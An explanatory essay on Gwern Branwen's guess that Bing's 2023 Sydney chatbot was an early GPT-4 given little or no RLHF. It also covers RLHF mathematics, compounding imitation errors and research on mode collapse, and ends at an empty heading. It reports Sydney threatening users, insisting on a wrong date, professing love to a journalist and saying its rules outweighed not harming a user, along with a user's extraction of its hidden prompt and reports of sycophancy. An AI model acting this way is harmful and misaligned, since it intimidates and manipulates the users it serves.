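# Gwern Branwen's comments on Bing Sydney, RLHF and the conduct of AI labs

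## Background: Gwern, the Bing chatbot and how such models were trained

Gwern Branwen is the pen name of an independent writer on machine learning whose forum comments often come up in arguments about artificial intelligence. The best known dates from 17 February 2023, ten days after Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. By then the chatbot, code-named Sydney internally, had produced threats against some users and a declaration of love to a journalist. In the comment, Gwern guessed at how the chatbot had been trained. Other comments by Gwern discuss how training on human approval narrows what a model writes, and how AI companies behave when they are in a hurry.

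### Gwern and LessWrong

Most of Gwern Branwen's longer writing appears on Gwern.net. Branwen says the site covers AI, psychology and statistics and owes much of its reputation to essays on AI scaling, the practice of improving models by making them larger and training them with more data and computing power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Branwen in person while protecting Branwen's anonymity, credits Branwen with being one of the first to foresee the scaling of language models. The essay behind that reputation, "The Scaling Hypothesis", dates from 2020. Two years later, Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the trend was intact: "the curves have not bent".

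In the same 2022 text, Gwern wrongly predicted that the largest technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. In a bracketed note added later, Gwern calls this "the most important wrong prediction" of the piece and attributes the error to the panic that ChatGPT's success caused among those companies. Bing's chatbot is a very clear counterexample to the prediction. Gwern held no post at Microsoft or OpenAI, and in 2023 relied on public statements, press reports, rumour and users' screenshots.

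The Bing comment appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation whose community has overlapped with LessWrong's ever since. LessWrong's FAQ describes the site as "a community dedicated to improving our reasoning and decision-making". Readers vote comments up or down, and a long comment can draw as much attention as an article.

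Authors can also edit a comment after posting it, which makes predictions harder to score. A few days after Gwern posted the comment, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz copied it in full in *AI #1*. In that copy, Gwern ends the opening paragraph by remarking that the guess seems to explain everything so far. In the forum's current version, Gwern then adds a sentence declaring "I was right". Even the early copy contains passages marked as edits. Gwern helpfully labels such additions but does not date them, so a fair scoring has to start from the early copy and treat "I was right" as a separate claim.

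### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

In 2022 and early 2023, developers usually trained chatbots like ChatGPT in three stages. The first stage produces a base model, a neural network that learns from an enormous body of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Training adjusts the network to minimize −log p(next token | preceding text), which raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any document in the same style, whether it is a recipe, a contract or an argument on a message board, but it has no settled character. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since questions often follow one another in texts such as exam papers.

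Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developers gather example conversations in which the assistant's side is written the way they want, and continue training on those using the same mathematics as before. This is quick and fairly dependable, since anyone with working training code and a set of dialogues can do it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is harder. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula converts a difference in scores into the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

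P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A two-point lead, for instance, corresponds to a chance of about 88%. In the last step, the chatbot generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a chatbot that optimises against it without restraint ends up writing strange text that happens to score highly. Developers therefore usually subtract a charge, the KL penalty, for moving away from the model they started with. For a prompt x and an answer y, training then maximises the average, over the chatbot's own answers, of

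r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π is the model in training, π₀ the starting model and β a number that sets how much drift costs. If training has made some answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the charge for that answer is β times 2.3.

The important difference for the arguments about Sydney is that supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate existing examples, while RLHF scores the model's own outputs. Suppose a model tends to insult users who correct it, and no example conversation includes a correction. Supervised fine-tuning then does nothing directly to discourage the habit. With RLHF, if the insult comes up during training, raters mark it down and it becomes less likely. The difference between the methods can grow over a long conversation, because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After one odd reply,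 it is continuing an odd conversation, and a set of tidy sample dialogues contains few of those. Supervised fine-tuning can still help if the examples include a calm response to a rude user, and RLHF does little about behaviour that the raters never see.

Many practitioners use "fine-tuning" for any extra training on top of a base model, including RLHF, but Gwern uses it only for training by imitation.

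Besides training the model, developers place hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. Bing also used retrieval, meaning it ran web searches and put the results into the model's input. ChatGPT had no live search at that time.

### From the Indian pilot to the five-turn limit

Microsoft began testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020, using what a company spokesperson called "earlier models" (Fortune, 2023). The approval of later tests there was disputed. On 23 November 2022 a user in India, posting as Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum that the bot was misbehaving. Gupta pasted in some of its replies, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) highlighted others, including "I do not need or want your feedback" and a running fantasy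 about a battle between the bot's creator and someone called Sophia.

Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but noted that they closely resembled the ones journalists received three months later. The date makes forgery less likely, because a forger in November 2022 would have had no famous Sydney transcripts to copy. It is less clear which model wrote the replies, because "earlier models" could refer to several. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive on the Bing team, at first tweeted that a year of running Sydney in several markets had brought "literally zero" complaints of this kind. He conceded afterwards that the team seemed to have overlooked some, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*.

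OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week after Gupta's complaint, and it drew an estimated 100 million users in about two months. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner since 2019, responded with the new Bing on 7 February 2023. Microsoft (2023) announced that it would be available immediately in a limited desktop preview, with a waiting list, and promised to reach millions of people within weeks.

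Microsoft's announcement was vague about the underlying model. It described a "next-generation" OpenAI language model, more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search, which drew on "key learnings and advancements from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5". This could mean that Microsoft had reused ChatGPT's human-feedback training, or something much looser. Microsoft used the name Prometheus for its "collection of capabilities and techniques" for working with the OpenAI model, though people soon used it for the model itself. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, would not say whether that model was GPT-4, OpenAI's then-unreleased successor to GPT-3.5.

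Problems appeared within days. In one early exchange, a user asked where the new Avatar film was showing. According to Willison, Bing's reply gave the release date as 16 December 2022 and described the film as not yet out, but a later reply correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2023. In the argument that followed, the chatbot's messages insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and included the line "You have not been a good user".

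Marvin von Hagen extracted what appeared to be Bing's hidden instructions and posted them on Twitter. When he asked the chatbot a few days later what it thought of him, it searched the web, found his tweet, and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It also wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you".

The most famous conversation was with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), Roose recalls writing a week earlier that the new Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He changed his mind after a two-hour session in which the chatbot declared its love for him and insisted that he was not happy in his marriage. Some of the transcript is weak evidence about the model, because Roose asked for the dark material. He invited the chatbot to describe its "shadow self",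 and Mowshowitz thought its first reply was a very good response to that prompt. The chatbot later listed destructive acts, after Roose had asked what giving in to such dark wishes would involve. The declaration of love is harder to attribute to his prompts. He had asked for a secret, which invited an intimate reply, but the chatbot kept professing its love after he said he was married.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gathered the Avatar and von Hagen exchanges with others in a LessWrong post, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, which he expanded to eleven examples. He included only cases with screenshots and admitted that he could not be certain all of them were real. He believed them because they shared the same failures and the same repetitive phrasing, which he thought a person would find hard to fake. The collection shows that the behaviour happened to several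 unconnected people, but it cannot be used to estimate how often, because it does not count the ordinary searches that went smoothly.

Under the post, John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, objected to the word "misaligned". He argued, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a language model can output a threat without anything inside it planning harm, so the threat is not evidence of an intention to harm. Hubinger replied that he had chosen the examples by whether the chatbot was doing what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. By that test Sydney was clearly misaligned, since no company wants its search engine to insult customers. Hubinger's reply does not refute Wentworth's point, but the question of how Sydney was trained does not depend on what, if anything, the chatbot intended.

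Microsoft responded by capping chats at five turns per session and fifty per day, according to its post *The new Bing & Edge*. A turn was one question and one reply, and after five the user had to clear the conversation and start again. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates the change to 17 February, ten days after the launch. Microsoft's stated reason was that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". An earlier company post had said that the risk began at fifteen or more questions and that the model sometimes picked up the user's tone. This explanation fits Roose's two-hour conversation reasonably well, but it fits the Avatar exchange less well because the replies there went wrong almost at once.

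### The puzzle in mid-February 2023

Microsoft's account also left out the widespread comparison with ChatGPT. ChatGPT held long conversations too, and people prodded it just as hard, yet it rarely threatened anyone unless a user had persuaded it to play a villain. Both products rested on OpenAI's models. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press, in a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT and that it was "utterly bizarre that Microsoft decided to remove those guardrails". Narayanan was assuming that the guardrails had been there in the first place.

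Hubinger's "scary hypothesis" in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* was that Bing ran on a larger model and that such failures are harder to train out of larger models. Microsoft refused to name the model, so nobody outside the company could check even whether it was larger. Other commenters suspected that the problem came from the hidden instructions, which seemed to tell the chatbot to resist manipulation and might have made it prickly. Another suggested that Bing had gone through RLHF, like ChatGPT, but with a badly chosen target personality. In that case, the raters would have had to reward, or at least let pass, much behaviour that Microsoft clearly did not want.

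On the day of the five-turn limit, Gwern posted his answer that the model had probably never been through RLHF. On 19 February, Willison shared this explanation with the wider audience of his blog in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, and said it matched some of his own suspicions. Mowshowitz weighed it against the alternatives and put "the bulk of the probability" on it.

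## A deployed product's behaviour: was Sydney a GPT-4 without RLHF?

Gwern's comment of 17 February 2023 makes three claims, which fared differently. The first is that the model behind Sydney was a version of GPT-4. The second is that Microsoft had an early copy, from before OpenAI finished the model. The third, and best known, is that Microsoft fine-tuned this copy on sample dialogues and gave it little or no RLHF.

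Gwern had never used Sydney. When another commenter asked about this under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Gwern explained that by the time the chatbot looked interesting, the waiting list was long and Microsoft was already locking it down.

### Which model it was

In February, Gwern thought it "more likely than not" that Sydney was a GPT-4 model. Microsoft had called the model more powerful than ChatGPT, Nadella had pointedly declined to name it, and rumours of GPT-4's release were growing. A journalist had also reported that law firms were already using a GPT-4 product called Harvey. Users found Bing faster than ChatGPT, which is odd for a larger model, but GPT-4 was rumoured to run only part of its network for each token. Gwern conceded that Microsoft might instead have given Bing more hardware. Parakhin tweeted that Bing fell back on a cheaper model as much as possible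 to save capacity, which may also explain its speed.

Some readers suspected that Sydney was a smaller model that looked clever because of its search results. They pointed to RETRO, a DeepMind design that looks up passages in a large text collection as it writes. Gwern replied that Sydney had solved a coded message asking for three celebrities whose first names began with a letter that the solver had to calculate. Search results would hardly help with that. But another commenter gave the puzzle to ChatGPT, which sometimes solved it and sometimes decoded "celebrities" as "celeries", so solving it was poor evidence of a stronger model. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) reports that Parakhin described Bing in August 2023 as using "retrieval-augmented inference", and notes that the underlying model was GPT-4.

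Gwern wavered too. An anonymous contact said that the model was not GPT-4. Parakhin confirmed that it could not look at images, which GPT-4 was rumoured to do, but also called it the best model OpenAI had produced to date. Unable to reconcile these statements, Gwern suggested assuming that Prometheus was "maybe some GPT-3 version" with a lot of extra training, and thought that the answer didn't matter much.

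On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi wrote that users of the new Bing had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". GeekWire reported that people had largely assumed this but Microsoft had never confirmed it. Gwern's original guess was therefore right, though not far ahead of other people's. A post by an employee of the prediction site Manifold, *Chat GPT-4 is already here!!*, recalls that the site's market on the question had hovered at a "stubborn 50-60%".

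### How early the copy was

In February, Gwern argued that OpenAI had probably given Microsoft something limited, "perhaps just a checkpoint", meaning a copy of a model saved at some point during training. In an edit added after Microsoft's announcement, he suggested more specifically that OpenAI had handed over a snapshot from partway through GPT-4's training, already smarter than GPT-3.5 but weaker than the finished model.

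Gwern had two reasons for this. Sydney had seemed less capable than GPT-4's published test results implied, and a model that finished training in August 2022 would barely have been ready for Microsoft to see that summer. But Microsoft had already said "early version" by then, so Gwern was interpreting an announcement and deserves little credit for a prediction.

A simpler reading is that Microsoft received the complete base model in August and fine-tuned it separately. A LessWrong commenter noted that August is still summer, and that OpenAI spent the six months before GPT-4's release training it with human feedback. Microsoft's copy would then have been early only in that it predated OpenAI's RLHF. Mehdi's statement fits either reading, and Sydney could have lacked RLHF under both.

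### The evidence for skipped RLHF

Gwern's best evidence was the chatbot's style. Base models often fall into loops, repeating a phrase with small changes, and Sydney did this conspicuously. ChatGPT hardly ever did, presumably because human raters marked repetition down. Sydney's poetry also differed from ChatGPT's. It would attempt unrhymed verse, which ChatGPT generally refused to write, and its rhymed poems were more varied.

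These observations distinguish Sydney from ChatGPT, but they do not show which training step was missing. In a different LessWrong discussion, a commenter pointed out that two other models without RLHF, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's early-2022 LaMDA, did not repeat themselves like this, so competent supervised fine-tuning can apparently remove the repetition. Sydney's repetition therefore suggests that Microsoft trained it badly, perhaps on poor dialogues, and is only weak evidence about whether it had RLHF.

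One exchange in Gwern's own collection of tweets is some evidence against the guess that Sydney was a GPT-4 without RLHF. A user complained to Parakhin that Bing showed severe mode collapse when asked for a joke, returning to the same few, and Parakhin agreed that the model had this problem. Gwern elsewhere treats such narrowing as a typical effect of RLHF. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of dialogues might also cause it, so the jokes do not refute the guess, but they deserve as much attention as the poems.

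Another commenter raised sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's beliefs. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that large models were sycophantic with or without RLHF, yet Sydney was famous for arguing. The commenter had tried to reproduce the result on OpenAI's models and found sycophancy in some of the models with further training but in none of the base models. If that pattern held for Bing, it would support Gwern's view. Gwern, however, called the evidence ambiguous. Anthropic's largest base model gave the sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, against 50% for chance, and Gwern doubted that anyone could distinguish those rates using screenshots on social media.

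Gwern also studied how Microsoft's staff described the training. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led the company's responsible-AI engineering, said that Microsoft was working with OpenAI "to improve the model behavior through fine-tuning". She also described a simulator in which the model played a hostile user and held thousands of potentially harmful conversations with Bing. The same OpenAI model then labelled the results, following guidelines adapted from those expert linguists use. Bird never mentioned reinforcement learning or a reward model. Gwern thought the omission significant in such a long description, because RLHF would have been the hardest part of the work.

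It is suggestive, but Bird was speaking at a product launch, and many practitioners count RLHF as fine-tuning. Gwern's other inference from her talk is weaker. Gwern took the thousands of harmful conversations as a "huge red flag", because people had needed ingenuity to make ChatGPT misbehave. But Bird was counting attempts to provoke Bing, and she did not say how many succeeded.

### Ten weeks or six months

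The comment's other main argument is that Microsoft had too little time for RLHF. Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gwern, counting to the date of the comment, gives the interval as two and a half months and calls it "simply not possible" to rebuild the whole RLHF process and fit it into a search engine so fast. He argues that an engineer facing that deadline would choose supervised fine-tuning instead.

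According to a footnote to the comment, the real period may have been longer, "more like 6" months, because Nadella had described seeing Prometheus in the summer of 2022. The complaint from India, which Willison dates to a week before ChatGPT's release, also shows that a chatbot called Sydney was already talking to users. Gwern replied that work on the product only became urgent after ChatGPT, and that six months was still short for a team without OpenAI's years of experience.

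Even then, the argument only rules out Microsoft building RLHF from scratch. OpenAI already knew how to do RLHF and could have supplied a model trained with it. Gwern answered that the two companies shared as little as possible, and that OpenAI would not give away the "crown jewels", its data from users and paid raters. But OpenAI could have kept the data and delivered a model trained on it. When Parakhin mentioned RLHF in March, Gwern himself suggested that OpenAI had had enough time "to ship fixed models". If OpenAI was willing to do that in March, its secrecy about data is a poor reason to think it couldn't have supplied an RLHF-trained model in February.

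Gwern's view of the dialogues has more support. Parakhin wrote that the first Sydney had used an in-house model called Turing-Megatron, and that the team had moved to OpenAI's gradually. This fits Gwern's view that Microsoft had put a new model into an old chatbot project. Microsoft had run chatbots for years, including Xiaoice, which was popular with young people in China, and Gwern suspected that Sydney had picked up its flirting, bickering and emoji from their data. Bird's talk supports the idea that Sydney had some kind of fine-tuning, but neither she nor Parakhin identified the examples used for it.

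### Why long conversations went wrong

Gwern's explanation for how a polite search assistant could end up threatening people was a known weakness of imitation learning. One mistake takes the learner into situations its examples don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. Gwern calls this the "DAgger problem", after an algorithm that corrects it by asking an expert what to do in the situations the learner actually reaches.

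Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010. Suppose that a chatbot has a probability ε of giving a bad reply at each turn while the conversation is still normal, and that the conversation lasts T turns. In the worst case it never recovers, so every reply after the first bad one is bad too. There are T opportunities for the first mistake, and each can spoil at most T replies, so the expected number of bad replies is at most

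ε · T²

Doubling the length of the conversation can therefore quadruple the number of bad replies. If ε is 1%, a chatbot that never recovers averages about 0.15 bad replies in a five-turn chat and about 11 in a fifty-turn chat. One that always recovers immediately averages 0.05 in the shorter chat and 0.5 in the longer one. On this account, Microsoft's five-turn limit was a crude but sensible fix.

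Gwern thought that RLHF, which trains a model on its own replies, was why ChatGPT tended to recover from strange exchanges while Sydney became steadily wilder. The mechanism is real. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in language models that learn long tasks from a teacher's recorded work, where one early mistake can derail everything that follows. But the theoretical bound on such errors is an upper limit and does not predict that a particular chatbot will reach it. When a commenter asked for evidence that RLHF makes models more robust than supervised fine-tuning does, Gwern believed that some RLHF papers had shown it but did not name a result.

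Parakhin had a more mundane explanation. In long chats, he wrote, there was "a tagging issue", and the model mixed up who had said what. It then continued the pattern of the conversation, so if someone was arguing, the argument would probably go on. Users had found they could trigger this by writing rude or strange things for several turns, until the model began predicting the user's next message instead of replying. His team had noticed the drift only recently, because most chats lasted one to three turns.

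The two explanations are compatible, because mislabelled speakers would put a model in the kind of unfamiliar situation where an imitator does badly. But the explanations imply different fixes. If Parakhin was right, correcting the labels should be enough, whereas on Gwern's account the model needs different training. The public transcripts aren't enough to choose between them, because Microsoft changed the limits, the prompts and the models within a few weeks. Parakhin's explanation also works for a model trained with RLHF, so the failures in long chats are weaker evidence that Sydney lacked RLHF than Gwern supposed.

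Neither explanation accounts for the start of the Avatar argument, where Bing got the year wrong almost immediately. Gwern suggested that if the fine-tuning examples all contained the name Sydney and a date in 2022, the model might have learned both so thoroughly that editing its instructions could not remove them.

### The leaked instructions

That idea brought Gwern into a dispute over the hidden instructions that users had extracted. Gwern first called the leaks fake and thought Sydney was inventing a plausible prompt from its fine-tuning examples. Some versions ran to several pages and included commands for deleting or updating the model's knowledge, which no such system could carry out. Parakhin had also told the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that the real prompt would contain "some few-shots" (worked examples), but the published text had none.

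Another commenter did not "buy this for a second", because they had repeatedly extracted the same text without a web search and it had changed when Microsoft updated Bing. Memorised training examples would not have changed. The commenter later recovered a sample conversation with a "Human A", apparently one of the missing examples. Gwern retreated to saying that the leaks were neither entirely real nor complete, and were therefore useless as evidence.

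By 14 February, Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, had confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine. Parakhin's remark suggests that they were incomplete, and the longer versions may well have mixed real instructions with invention. But it was wrong to call the rules fake, and the mistake affects the theory. The genuine instructions called the chatbot Sydney and told it not to reveal the name. The model could have got the name from them, so its use of the name is no longer a sign of what was in the fine-tuning data.

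### "I was right"

Gwern later added, near the top of the comment, that Sydney being "a non-RLHFed GPT-4 has now been confirmed". Microsoft's announcement confirms only that Sydney was GPT-4. For the claim that it was not trained with RLHF, Gwern relies on a tweet and a newspaper report.

Parakhin posted the tweet on 1 March 2023, when Bing was introducing a choice between more creative and more precise answers. Asked what the switch changed, he listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts, etc." Gwern thought this contrasted models that had only been fine-tuned with new ones that had RLHF, and inferred that Microsoft might not have used RLHF before. The more natural reading is that each model had been both fine-tuned and trained with RLHF, in different ways. Either way, the tweet shows that Bing was using RLHF three weeks after the launch, but not when it started.

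In June, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot built on an unreleased GPT-4 without training it more. According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI said it would take time to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". Jacob Roach, writing for Digital Trends, thought events had proved the warning right. Gwern called the report "further proof" that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. The report is good evidence that OpenAI considered the model unfinished, but more training could mean a first round of RLHF, a longer one, or something else.

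OpenAI staff have described GPT-4 before RLHF in ways that fit Gwern's theory. In The Atlantic's 2023 article *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, recalls that the raw model tended to be "a bit of a mirror" of the user. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, says it could suggest manipulative ways to persuade someone to go on a date. A model like that could plausibly have become Sydney, though neither was talking about Bing.

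The most direct evidence against the guess came in December 2023, when Charles Duhigg reported in The New Yorker that Microsoft had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4 after testers got the model to role-play a sexual predator. Hundreds of workers put questions to the model, saw two answers side by side and chose the better one. Duhigg called this RLHF, and it is the standard method, so he had not confused it with supervised fine-tuning.

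Gwern posted the passage on LessWrong and wrote, "I don't know how to reconcile this." Gwern favoured the explanation that Duhigg's sources at Microsoft had blurred the order of events, and that the company did the RLHF after Sydney had embarrassed it. The same article quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as saying "You have to experiment in public". But Gwern allowed that the original interpretation might be wrong, and that Microsoft might have used RLHF so incompetently that nobody noticed.

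Incompetence may be too strong a word. Duhigg's examples concern dangerous or improper requests, such as how to talk to a twelve-year-old about sex. Parakhin also said that his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and responsible-AI issues before the launch. Raters who judged answers to questions like these would have taught the model to handle them carefully, but might never have seen it declare its love late in a two-hour conversation. A narrow round of RLHF before the launch would fit Duhigg's account and most of Sydney's behaviour without requiring his sources to have mixed up their dates, though nothing published confirms this version either.

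Parakhin discussed Sydney in April 2026 on the Latent Space podcast episode *Shopify’s AI Phase Transition* (2026). According to its notes, the episode explains why Sydney's personality "was not an accident" and covers "deliberately shaping AI character". Microsoft surely did not intend the threats, but this makes it less likely that the whole persona was left over from old chat data. It also lends some support to the commenters who thought in February 2023 that Microsoft had trained Sydney to play a different character. Microsoft could have shaped the character through sample dialogues, instructions or RLHF, and the notes don't show which.

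"I was right" is therefore too strong. Sydney was an early GPT-4, and it probably had less RLHF than ChatGPT, or RLHF of a narrower kind. We still don't know whether it had none. Gwern described the evidence more fairly in the reply to the New Yorker article than in the edit, which remains near the top of the original comment.

### The guess as evidence about RLHF

The difference between no RLHF and not enough RLHF matters because people soon used the guess to argue about whether RLHF research had done more good than harm. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, had written a LessWrong post on that question. Critics worried that the research had helped AI companies turn language models into products and so sped up the race between them. Christiano thought the practical gain over supervised training was modest, and cited comparisons between text-davinci-002 and its RLHF-trained successor,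 text-davinci-003.

One of the critics cited Sydney in reply, arguing that if Gwern was right, Microsoft had tried the next best method and ended up with an "economically unviable" chatbot, whereas RLHF had produced ChatGPT. Gwern added that average scores on ordinary test questions are a poor guide to how a product will hold up once thousands of people try to break it. Christiano's comparison also left out retrieval, which let users influence Sydney through what they posted online.

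In this discussion, the commenter who replied about text-davinci-002 and LaMDA accepted that Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly, but argued that supervised training on highly rated examples could do much better. If so, Sydney shows the effects of bad data and can't be used to measure the value of RLHF. The critic thought this was plausible but doubted it, and offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone, Sydney's failures would still be substantially worse than ChatGPT's. Parakhin's tweet of 1 March mentioned RLHF, so Microsoft never ran that experiment.

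The critic's argument is also partly circular. Gwern had inferred that Sydney lacked RLHF largely because it behaved so much worse than ChatGPT. That inference assumes RLHF makes a large difference, so the same behaviour cannot be independent evidence that it does. Getting such evidence would require training one copy of a base model with RLHF and another without it, then comparing them.

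## Controlled experiments: narrowed writing, and personas learned from text

Researchers have since compared copies of the same base model after different kinds of training, mostly to study variety in writing rather than bad behaviour in long chats. Their results are relevant to Gwern's claim that RLHF causes mode collapse, a loss of variety in what a model writes. The evidence is much less direct for Gwern's claim that text about Sydney would carry the persona into later models.

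### Why ChatGPT kept rhyming

When ChatGPT came out, Gwern, like many people, was impressed by its long runs of flawless rhyming verse. Earlier GPT-3 models had rhymed much less convincingly. Jan Leike of OpenAI denied that the company had done anything special, such as adding a rhyming dictionary.

After reading more of the poems, Gwern concluded that ChatGPT had not learned to rhyme in general. Nearly everything it wrote was in regular four-line stanzas with end rhymes and upbeat endings, and it kept rhyming even when told not to. It did badly when someone else chose the words. Gwern asked it to explain a simple pun and got six different explanations, all wrong. Sawicki and colleagues (2023) had similar trouble getting OpenAI's models to imitate Walt Whitman, who is famous for not rhyming. Even with 17 of Whitman's poems as examples in the prompt, only about a quarter of the results avoided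 the usual rhymed stanzas.

Gwern's explanation starts with tokenisation. A language model receives each token as a number, and the numbers for "rough" and "stuff" don't show that the words rhyme, so the model has to memorise rhyming pairs. Human raters tend to reward rhyme because they can recognise it easily, whereas unrhymed verse is harder to judge. The reward model also receives text as tokens and can recognise only the pairs it has memorised. A chatbot trained against it therefore scores most reliably by writing only poems whose lines end in those pairs.

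One commenter tried some unusual words and found that ChatGPT rhymed many of them correctly. Gwern objected that the model could answer with rhymes it had memorised, and that a proper test would be to give it two words and ask whether they rhyme. The distinction is fair, but Gwern offered impressions rather than test scores.

Another commenter said that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did not have this problem. Gwern agreed that it was very good at poetry. He had first guessed that Anthropic had less rated text, but later thought it was because Anthropic generated its training examples from a list of written principles. Few of those examples would involve poems, and nothing in the principles favoured rhyme, so Claude would keep the base model's range. Claude's skill at poetry fits the theory, but Claude also had a different base model and different data.

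In a later note, *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Gwern attributes the rhyming to tokenisation combined with "RLHF and/or rater biases". Rater biases could contribute without RLHF, because biased ratings can also influence a model through other training methods.

### What the KL penalty allows

With a KL penalty, RLHF weighs the reward r against β times the drift from the starting model π₀. This trade-off has an exact solution. Define

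π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so the best possible model is π\*. In other words, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

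Suppose that 40% of a base model's poems rhyme and that rhyming adds 1 point of reward. The odds of a rhymed poem start at 40 to 60, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β). The share of rhymed poems rises to about 64% at β = 1 and about 97% at β = 0.25. A moderate preference for rhyme among raters can therefore nearly eliminate unrhymed poems if the penalty is weak.

By the same formula, the KL penalty discourages a model from telling one joke every time just because it scores slightly higher than the others. Gwern argued that nothing in RLHF discourages this, because it has no reward for novelty. If the starting model tells a joke 1% of the time and that joke scores 0.1 points more than the others, the optimum at β = 0.25 raises its share only to about 1.5%. Telling it every time would add a penalty of about 1.15 points for a gain of 0.1. In an experiment that Gwern quotes, the same 25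 jokes made up over 90% of the 1,008 that ChatGPT told. Collapse onto a few jokes requires larger differences in reward, a much weaker penalty, training that ends up far from the optimum, or a starting model that was already narrow.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose one source of larger differences. They argue that people prefer familiar text, and model the reward as true quality plus α · log π₀(y|x), a bonus for answers that the base model already finds likely. The optimum then becomes proportional to

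π₀(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If a base model writes one of two equally good poems four times as often as the other, and γ is 3, the trained model writes the more common one 64 times as often. This "typicality bias" can favour rhyme over blank verse and also narrow the range of rhymed poems.

To measure α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score, yet raters still tended to find the more predictable one more helpful. α was estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since the more predictable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, but a model trained on the ratings will become more conventional either way.

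### The first famous case was not RLHF

People were already blaming RLHF for mode collapse before ChatGPT. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous writer Janus (2022) described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered the question "are bugs real?" almost the same way every time. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, produced nonsense before it restored variety.

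The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF". Janus learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and added a prominent correction and an apology for helping to spread the mistake. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on samples that people rated highly. Supervised training on selected examples can therefore cause mode collapse too, although human preferences still determined which examples the model imitated.

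Around the time of GPT-4's release, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture went further, arguing on LessWrong that RLHF did not appear to cause more mode collapse than supervised fine-tuning. They compared the base model code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 and the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. On five prompts asking for random numbers, they measured the entropy of each model's choice, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over many numbers. The RLHF model did not share the fixation on 97, and no model consistently had the lowest entropy.

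They also repeated a test in which text-davinci-002 kept ending a story with the narrator leaving. The older davinci model, which had no such training, used that ending in six of ten attempts. They argued on theoretical grounds that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model close to its starting point, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence was thin. They had at first compared against the wrong base model, and correcting this weakened one of their results. They later added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed an RLHF model with lower entropy than its base model.

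Gwern replied that he had spent hours asking text-davinci-003 for Japanese waka verse without getting one usable poem, while text-davinci-002 varied its topics and forms easily. He argued that the entropy of the next token was the wrong thing to measure. A chess grandmaster playing a weak opponent may have many good moves each turn that all lead to victory. Likewise, a model can have many ways of wording each sentence and still end every story with a wedding. Gwern suggested comparing the meanings of whole texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. One of the Conjecture researchers had tried this with OpenAI's embeddings and given up because they placed similar stories far apart.

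### Separating the stages of training

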